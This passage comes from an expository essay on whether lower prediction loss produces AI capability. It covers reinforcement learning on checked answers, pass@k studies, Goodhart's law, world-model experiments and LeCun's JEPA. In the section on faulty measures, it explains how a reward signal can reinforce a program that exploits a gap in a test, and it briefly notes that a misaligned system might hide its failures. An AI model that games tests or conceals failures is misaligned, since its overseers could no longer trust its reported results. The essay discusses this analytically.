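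Sudden abilities are compatible with premise 2, because lower loss still brings them, but they make the premise less useful to a developer. In Du and colleagues' experiment, a developer whose model was still above the threshold could have kept lowering the loss for a long time without seeing any progress in mathematics, and could not have told from the loss that progress was near. Du and colleagues add that nobody can guarantee that larger models will cross further thresholds.

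### Equal loss and unequal abilities

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced models with the same loss but different abilities. They generated simplified text from known sources so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, then trained models with up to 730 million parameters until the models almost reached it. They then tested how well each model could learn a new task, such as identifying a hidden property of a sentence.

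Larger models did better on new tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models also kept improving on these tasks when pre-training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Adding a second training objective meant to spoil performance on new tasks made the models do worse on them without changing the loss.

They also considered a "look-up table", a model whose internal representation of a text contains only the correct probabilities. Its loss is as low as possible, yet a simple classifier learned the new tasks better from an ordinary trained model's internal representations than from the look-up table's. Even perfect prediction therefore doesn't guarantee internal representations that are useful for other tasks.

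Liu and colleagues obtained these results close to the lowest possible loss, which nobody could reach with real text at the time. Du and colleagues note that large language models usually finish training well above that loss, so the differences may be smaller in practice.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem with real text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task. The researchers took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different stages of pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pre-training did better on every task. After fine-tuning, a copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. It did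 about as well as a copy pre-trained on 1.5 trillion, half as many.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models on different amounts of text and added random noise of a fixed size to their parameters. The noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first, the benefit of more pre-training outweighed this growing fragility, but beyond a certain point the harm was greater. Fine-tuning, which also changes a model's parameters, had a similar effect. Under the same conditions, they did not see the problem in models with 7 billion parameters and up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. They also did not test reinforcement learning, so their result may be weak evidence about the largest current systems.

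The two teams disagree about whether longer pre-training helps; Liu and colleagues found that it did. But both show that loss doesn't measure how well a model responds to further training. Du and Huang's teams found a close link between loss and capability when they tested models straight after pre-training. The link seems weaker after fine-tuning, and nearly every model people use has had some further training.

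### Forecasting abilities from loss

Developers usually forecast what a large model will be able to do by recording the loss and task score of several small models, fitting a straight line (often after a mathematical transformation), and extending the line to the loss they expect of the large model. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed existing data and found that a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

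This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' correlation of −0.93. They compared models that were already good at the tasks, used text matched to the tests, and averaged over many tests. Forecasting one task from small models is harder because the small models may not be able to do the task at all.

Not all the failed forecasts count against premise 2, either. *Small-Scale Experiments* lists several kinds of irregular task, including some where ability appears suddenly and others where scores get worse as models grow, sometimes before recovering. Lower loss eventually helps on a task with a threshold, even though the scores don't fit a straight line. Only tasks on which better predictors keep doing worse contradict the premise, and the 39% figure doesn't estimate how common those tasks are.

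In a more favourable result described in the same paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size, training settings, network design and how text is split into tokens, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. This condition is demanding because developers often change their data. Premise 2 is therefore stronger when a developer is comparing two ways of learning from the same text than when the developer has to choose the text.

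### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to study whether abilities improve together is to ignore loss and look only at test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $a$. Researchers choose the values that make this formula fit the known scores as well as possible:

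$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The formula also lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on some of the same benchmarks as each of them.

Epoch AI summarizes each model's abilities in one number, which is 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). A single number is a useful summary because models that are better at one subject, such as mathematics, tend to be better at others, such as programming and general knowledge. This fits the claim in premise 2 that nobody has to invent each ability separately. But developers also work on all the popular benchmarks at once, so abilities could rise together even if each needed its own training.

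Epoch AI calculates the index from the test results of finished systems, which include the effects of everything developers do after pre-training. A rise of one point therefore does not correspond to any fixed fall in loss. Two systems could have the same pre-training loss but very different index values because one had better reinforcement learning. The rise from 125.8 to 167 shows that systems became much more capable, but not how much of the gain came from lower loss.

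Nostalgebraist expected larger language models to remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. Later systems did better than that, but their developers had also trained them on rewards, so the forecast's failure doesn't show that lower loss alone would have produced the improvement.

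## Training on rewards after pre-training

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers also let the model write out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. If these methods produce abilities that pre-training did not, premise 2 is too narrow, because it attributes all advanced capability to lower loss. A defender could widen it to say that capability comes from a better score on something measurable, whether loss or reward.

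### How a model learns from checked answers

A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check cheaply and reliably, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The check gives a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers want the highest possible average reward, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write as:

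$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a problem from the training collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer that the model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, writes. In words, $J$ is the share of problems the model would get right if it tried each one once.

In the most common kind of method, the model first writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker scores them. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the comparison as:

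$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is the "advantage" of answer $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Finally, the program adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three answers were correct, each would get +0.58 and the single wrong one −1.73, so an answer has a larger effect when its result is rarer.

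The program also limits how much it changes the model in one round. With a limit of 20%, raising the probability of a token in the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.12 can improve the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. The limit is there because the scores are for answers from the old version of the model, and they become a poor guide if the new version is very different.

If all four answers are wrong, the mean reward is zero and so is every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although this may be the kind of problem the developers want it to learn to solve. The model also learns nothing when all four answers are correct, so it learns only from problems that it solves in some attempts but not all.

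This signal is much sparser than the one in pre-training, where every token has its own error. In Khatri and colleagues' usual set-up, a model could write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before its solution, and all of those tokens shared a single reward. If a correct answer includes pointless steps, training reinforces those steps too.

Reinforcement learning of this kind fits premise 1 closely, because developers have a score and can try whatever raises it. Whether it fits premise 2 depends on where the model's abilities come from.

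### Whether the abilities are new

Yue and colleagues used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

The ranking of two models by pass@$k$ can reverse as $k$ grows. For example, a base model that solves every problem in a set 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. After reinforcement learning, it might solve half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half never. Its pass@1 would then be 45%, and its pass@256 only 50%.

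Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate with 256 attempts fell. They also found that base models gave high probability to the reasoning that trained models wrote, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions that the base models could already produce.

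A small model trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger one did better than its base model at every $k$. So the base models could have learned more, and the training method limited them.

If Yue and colleagues are right, a fairly strong form of premise 2 still holds, since pre-training supplied the abilities and rewards only made them dependable. But for many purposes, people mostly want dependability. A model that finds a correct proof once in 128 attempts is nearly useless to someone who has to read all 128, though a proof checker would make it useful.

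Other researchers got different results. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Its researchers reported that the trained model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The run was unusually long for its time, so the results may differ because others stopped training too early.

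Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in the same model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, its pass@1 rose but its pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On BoxNet, a reasoning task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

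They also proved that pass@k can rise at a given $k$ without any new strategy. If training raises the chance of success on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts goes from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the model could already solve it before training. This weakens BoxNet, and any similar result, as evidence that training creates new abilities. When Cheng and colleagues sorted the model's answers by strategy, 12.7% of those written after training used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But 16 answers are too few to show that the base model would never use it.

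Nobody can be sure what a model trained on real text has already learned, so Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two artificial operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit (going back to 0 after 9). Applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu trained the models on each operation separately until they were almost perfect at both, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two to four steps. Other copies were given 100 worked examples of combinations before reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of new combined problems solved on the first attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

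| Model | Separate operations only | With 100 combined examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |

Two of the models could do every step but learned nothing from rewards, because they never produced a complete solution for the checker to reward. Gemma had also failed all the test problems beforehand, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

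Qu argues that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning creates abilities, because it depends on what the base model can already do. This seems right. A model that goes from a few lucky successes to solving nearly half of all new problems has gained some ability, but the training needed those first successes to build on.

Developers can also supply the first successes. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved only after many attempts, or not at all in 256. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 20 worked solutions to such problems. Across five models, the average share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) ended 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it about half a point lower. The method needs a teacher who can write the solutions,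 and such a teacher may be hard to find for problems that nobody has solved.

### What pre-training contributes

Reinforcement learning could add abilities and still depend on lower loss. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could control all the training data. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles.

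Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher on puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and puzzle score was −0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning considered and −0.99 at the largest. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics across 14 stages of its pre-training. Springer and colleagues' finding that long pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune therefore doesn't seem to apply to reinforcement learning, at least at this scale.

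On easy puzzles, training the chess models on rewards mostly strengthened correct moves that they already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into a model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

These results support widening premise 2 rather than abandoning it. Lower loss gives a model a better starting point, and training on rewards then produces reliable skills that lowering the loss alone did not.

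### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores rise during reinforcement learning. They fitted this curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the share of held-out problems the model solves after training with compute $C$, and $R_0$ is its starting score. $A$ is the ceiling the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model reaches half of the possible gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. With $B=1$, the model reaches 91% of the possible gain at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at a hundred times.

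For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so small tests can mislead developers, as they can in pre-training. A larger model outperformed the smaller one while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

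The predictions covered new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues extended such curves to nearly twice the compute, and the curves predicted results well in mathematics but less reliably in programming and planning.

A developer can also spend compute when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, a roughly hundredfold increase in compute at answering time raised accuracy on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a roughly ten-thousandfold increase to go from 20% to 80%. This comparison is an estimate from the slopes, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, and a better training method could change it.

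Reinforcement learning can still be worth the money despite this comparison. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, and longer reasoning helps much more after training has taught the model to use it. The early gains were also cheap because developers had been using so little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by about 9%. Once the two stages use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies the bill by 5.5.

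### Where good scores run out

The widened premise covers only what developers can score. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this leaves out most of what people would want from a generally superhuman AI. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise. The internet holds a huge record of programming work itself, but only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them, so learning those jobs from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help, because the examples are missing. Reed also argues that automated researchers couldn't simulate the missing practice, because they couldn't tell whether the simulation was right, and because some of the information, such as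 what customers will buy, doesn't exist until customers choose. An AI that improved itself only against benchmarks would therefore seem to approach general superintelligence while its real abilities fell behind its scores.

The first step is the most doubtful. Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model got better at BoxNet after practising only mathematics, so practice in one field can help in another. But a Gemma model trained on the same problems got worse at BoxNet on the first attempt, and on many other tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse, so developers can't yet count on this transfer. Reed also concedes that reinforcement learning may generalise better than it seems to, and calls the claim about missing data partly a guess.

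The step about simulation is stronger for markets than for fields with fixed rules. AlphaZero could learn chess and Go by playing against itself because the rules determine who won, but no comparable rule determines whether a company is well run. Reed still expects AI to improve there once companies use it widely and learn from the results. The argument is therefore about how fast and by what route general superintelligence could arrive, and it gives no reason to think that capability will stop improving.

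If Reed is right, premises 2 and 3 differ less than they seem to. Like alignment, running a company has no reliable score that developers can train against in a data centre. But a company's failure usually becomes obvious, while a misaligned system might hide its failures.

### Faulty measures of capability

Scores can mislead even in programming, where checking seems easiest. The benchmark SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. Reed reports that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A model that passed 80% of the tasks might therefore have solved only a little over 40% acceptably.

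A checker can also be too strict and reject good work. Suppose that in a group of four answers, the only sound program fails a badly written test, and the only answer that passes is a program that exploits a gap in the test. The sound program gets an advantage of −0.58 and the other gets +1.73. Training then damages capability through reward hacking, because the model becomes more likely to exploit the gap and less likely to write the sound program.

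A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the attempts with correct final answers on the hardest AIME 2024 problems the models had solved. The trained model had at least one attempt with correct reasoning on only four of six problems, and the base model on five of six. The sample is small, but an automatic check of the final answer would have counted all of these problems as solved.

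Capability research, like alignment research, therefore depends on imperfect proxies. Capability researchers can repair theirs more easily, because a maintainer can read a rejected program and a mathematician can read a proof without having to wonder whether the work would have been different if nobody had looked.

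## Whether prediction produces a model of the world

Many critics of premise 2 say that advanced capability also needs a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. For example, a driver who has only memorised a few routes gets lost when the police close a road, because finding another way takes a mental map of the city.

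This criticism weakens premise 2 only if lower loss fails to produce the world model. Whether the criticism succeeds therefore depends on whether capable systems need a world model, whether training on prediction produces one, and whether the one it produces is good enough. If all three are true, a world model is one of the results of lower loss.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system are called world models, and adds that a world model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. Some researchers count any internal record of the current situation, such as the position of the pieces on a board. Others also require the system to predict what each action would lead to.

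### Whether capable agents need one

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves, however its developers trained it. This result counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses.

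In the proof, the environment has a finite number of states. An agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. It has at least two actions to choose from and never chooses at random. A world model here is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities, with a limit on how wrong they can be.

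A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice among several such sequences. Its depth, $n$, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent, and the proof measures it with a failure rate, $\delta$. If a perfect agent could achieve some goal 50% of the time, an agent with a $\delta$ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent does this well on every goal up to depth $n$, although the proof uses only a small subset of them.

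Richens and colleagues recover the world model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 30% of its attempts. The researchers would ask the robot to make ten attempts, and it could achieve the goal either with at most $r$ successes or with more than $r$. Its first action must show which of these it is aiming for.

If $r$ is 2, the chance of at most two successes is about 38%, so a perfect agent bets on more than two. If $r$ is 3, the chance of at most three successes is about 65%, so it switches to betting on at most three. An agent that switches at three is acting on a success rate between about 26% and 35%. Asking about more attempts narrows the range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

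An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. If $p$ is the true probability of an outcome and $\hat{p}$ is the estimate, the error is at most:

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

For a probability of 0.3, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent has a $\delta$ of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101. The limit is almost the same if the agent has a $\delta$ of 0.9 on goals up to depth 1,001. So even an agent that achieves very long goals only a tenth as often as a perfect one must have a fairly accurate model.

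The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the first agent's estimate could be off by nearly five times that probability. An agent could therefore be very competent and still know almost nothing about unlikely accidents.

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

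They also proved that the result doesn't hold for short-sighted agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so the probabilities can't be determined from its choices.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of the original theorem's assumptions: that the agent sees the whole state and that it never acts at random. Agents that act at random must still have learned their environment, but the estimate is less accurate and $\delta$ has to be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

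The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. It does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, nor does it show how to build such an agent. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem removes a main reason for trying to build general agents without learning a world model. They add that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

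None of this contradicts premise 2. If training on loss or reward produces an agent that is good at achieving long, varied goals, it has also produced a world model. The theorem doesn't establish whether training on prediction can produce such an agent.

### A board that the model never saw

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, a board game in which players place pieces on 64 squares and turn over their opponent's pieces. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move from the moves so far, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

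Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from a model's internal activity. The probes could be used to identify which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers altered the internal activity so that it encoded a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The model was therefore using the board information that the probes had detected to choose moves.

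The probes were small neural networks, so they might have computed the board from the moves instead of reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg addressed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that a much simpler, linear probe could recover the board if it labelled squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". They could also change the model's moves by adding to and subtracting from its internal activity.

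Memorised games don't explain the result either, because Othello-GPT kept predicting legal moves in unfamiliar branches of the game, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Small models can also predict legal moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), models trained on more than 20 million simulated games did so over 99% of the time, and even the smallest, with a single layer, did so about 95% of the time.

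*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar finding in a model trained on ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark could read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the internal activity of Llama-2, a language model from Meta. This shows that the model stores facts about places and times, but not that it can predict what an action would change. The Othello result goes further, because the Othello model has to update its representation of the board after each move.

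### A street map of Manhattan

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves very well, but a program can make legal moves almost all the time without tracking the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns of 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full. The paper also proves that a model has recovered the rules of its world if its predictions of what is legal are always exactly right, but this guarantee does not extend to a model that is nearly always right.

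They tested this on taxi routes. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and a third on routes that wandered at random. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time.

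The researchers then checked whether each model treated two different routes to the same place as equivalent. A compression score of 1 means that the model allows the same continuations after both routes. A distinction score measures how often the model recognised continuations that were legal in only one of two different situations. Finally, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

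| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the third model's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. They also took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model did not simply have the right map and make occasional errors.

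Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside this third model and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the encoded position to another intersection, the model's next turn was right for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases. Without the change, it was right for that position in none of them. They also found an internal compass that pointed towards the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

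According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model had a good map but produced strange routes because it sometimes lost track of its position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the true position weakens and a wrong one can replace it. Such moments were about 50 times as common in the test as on rides like those in training. Strengthening the correct pattern after every move raised the share of rides with only legal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%.

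They also questioned the compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the model had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. But the same fix raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, and a model that can't use its map reliably is still a problem for anyone who wants directions.

Their defence covers only the model trained on random routes. In the models trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes, they could reliably read off only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. All three models learned by next-token prediction, so the difference came mostly from the data. Random routes take a taxi to places and turns that efficient routes avoid. The random-route model also trained on almost three times as much text as the model trained on nearly shortest routes, so the kind of route may not fully explain the difference.

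Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The model trained on simulated games kept playing legally when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Internet text resembles championship games in that people write with a purpose and leave out most of what they could have written. But it is also far more varied than either set of games, so the comparison gives a reason for caution about large language models but doesn't support a firm prediction.

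### Planets without gravity

A model might also learn a version of the world that is good only for prediction. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the forces involved and applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on orbits would make the same advance.

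Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then gave the model a small number of correct gravitational forces and trained it further to predict the rest, which should have been easy if it had already learned something like Newton's laws.

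The model's predictions of the forces were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described those predictions. The true force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance, but five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. Three of them left out the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

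This comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the orbits contained very little information about that mass, which is part of the formula. That could explain errors in the size of the force, but not formulas that omit distance.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that a model groups situations by what can come next and ignores other differences. When they trained an Othello model further to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but the legal moves on that board frequently matched those on the true one. Such a board is good enough for predicting legal moves, but not for telling which player has more pieces.

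*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) repeated the planetary experiment in a simpler form. After the researchers changed how the model represented positions, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. It learned a Newtonian model only when they limited its input to the last two positions, which are enough to work out how a planet is moving. With a longer history, fitting an ellipse was apparently an easier way to predict the next position.

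These results come from small models trained on a single kind of data, so they don't show that large language models lack a world model. They do show that training a model to predict favours whatever representation predicts the training data well. The argument that very good prediction requires understanding is strongest when the data contain many different consequences of the same facts. Learning gravity would help a model more if it had to predict orbits, tides and falling apples than if it had to predict only orbits.

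### LeCun's case for a different loss

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs, is the best-known critic of the idea that predicting text leads to general intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he said at the 2026 VivaTech conference that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through large language models. He had made the same claim at Davos in January, according to Fortune (2026).

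LeCun accepts that these models are useful, and in the same VivaTech talk he called them superhuman at translation and some coding. But he thinks their skill with language misleads people. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said they "fool us into thinking they are smart". According to French Tech Journal's summary, his main objections are that the models can't predict the consequences of their actions, can't plan, and can't model the messy, high-dimensional real world.

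The last objection is why he considers tokens the wrong thing to predict. A language model can give every possible next token a probability, but a video has far too many possible next frames for that. A camera in a car might show a red light ahead and trees moving in the wind. A useful prediction is that the car in front will stop, but a model that has to predict every pixel must also predict how every leaf will move.

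LeCun's alternative is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of an image or video. An encoder turns the visible part, $x$, into a list of numbers, and another encoder does the same for the hidden part, $y$. A predictor then tries to get from the first list to the second. In a simple form, the loss is:

$$L = \left\lVert \text{Pred}(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\rVert$$

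Here $E$ is the encoder for the visible part, and $\bar{E}$ is usually a slowly updated copy of it. The encoder can leave out the leaves if nothing visible helps to predict them. It could also reach zero loss by giving every video the same summary, but the system would then learn nothing, so developers have to add safeguards such as the slow copy.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied this method to video. According to *World Models* (2026), the model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It then recognised 77.3% of the actions in a test of motion understanding. In a test on kitchen videos, its five best guesses at what a person would do next included the right action about 40% of the time.

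The developers then trained the model on 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how a robot's actions change what the camera sees. The resulting version, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled robot arms in new settings, grasping and moving objects without further training on those tasks. This is impressive with so little robot data, but people supplied the subgoals, and the tasks were much simpler than running a household.

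The taxi experiments give LeCun's idea some indirect support. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The model's compression score on random routes was 0.71, the highest of the objectives compared. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two models of the same size, the added objective raised the share of streets they could recover from 81.9% to 94.8%, but raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.56. The new objective also supplements next-token prediction, which LeCun wants to move away from.

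His claim that language models can't predict consequences at all seems too strong, since even Othello-GPT tracks what each move does to the board. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) supports a weaker version. In tests on AI agents that operate computers, models identified the result of a single step fairly reliably but were much worse at planning a whole procedure.

LeCun's criticism is most convincing for physical tasks. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he says that language models are "completely useless" on real signals such as industrial sensor data, and that this is why there are still no domestic robots. But an AI system that writes software or proves theorems works mostly with text and code, and by the theorem of Richens and colleagues, it needs a model only of the environment in which it pursues its goals. Someone could agree with LeCun about robots and still expect language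 models to become extremely capable at AI research. The approaches can also be combined. For example, V-JEPA 2's developers connected its encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos.

This criticism weakens premise 2 less than LeCun's rhetoric suggests. JEPA training also lowers a measured error, and developers can compare versions by trial and error, as premise 1 describes. LeCun mostly disputes which loss developers should lower, and over what data. Planning is the exception. V-JEPA 2-AC learned to predict the effects of the robot's actions, but its developers wrote the procedure that uses those predictions to search for a good action.

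## Planning and learning in unfamiliar settings

Choosing a good action takes more than predicting what each action would lead to. For V-JEPA 2-AC, people wrote the procedure that makes the choice. If people always have to do this, then somebody has to invent planning separately from prediction, and premise 2 is too strong.

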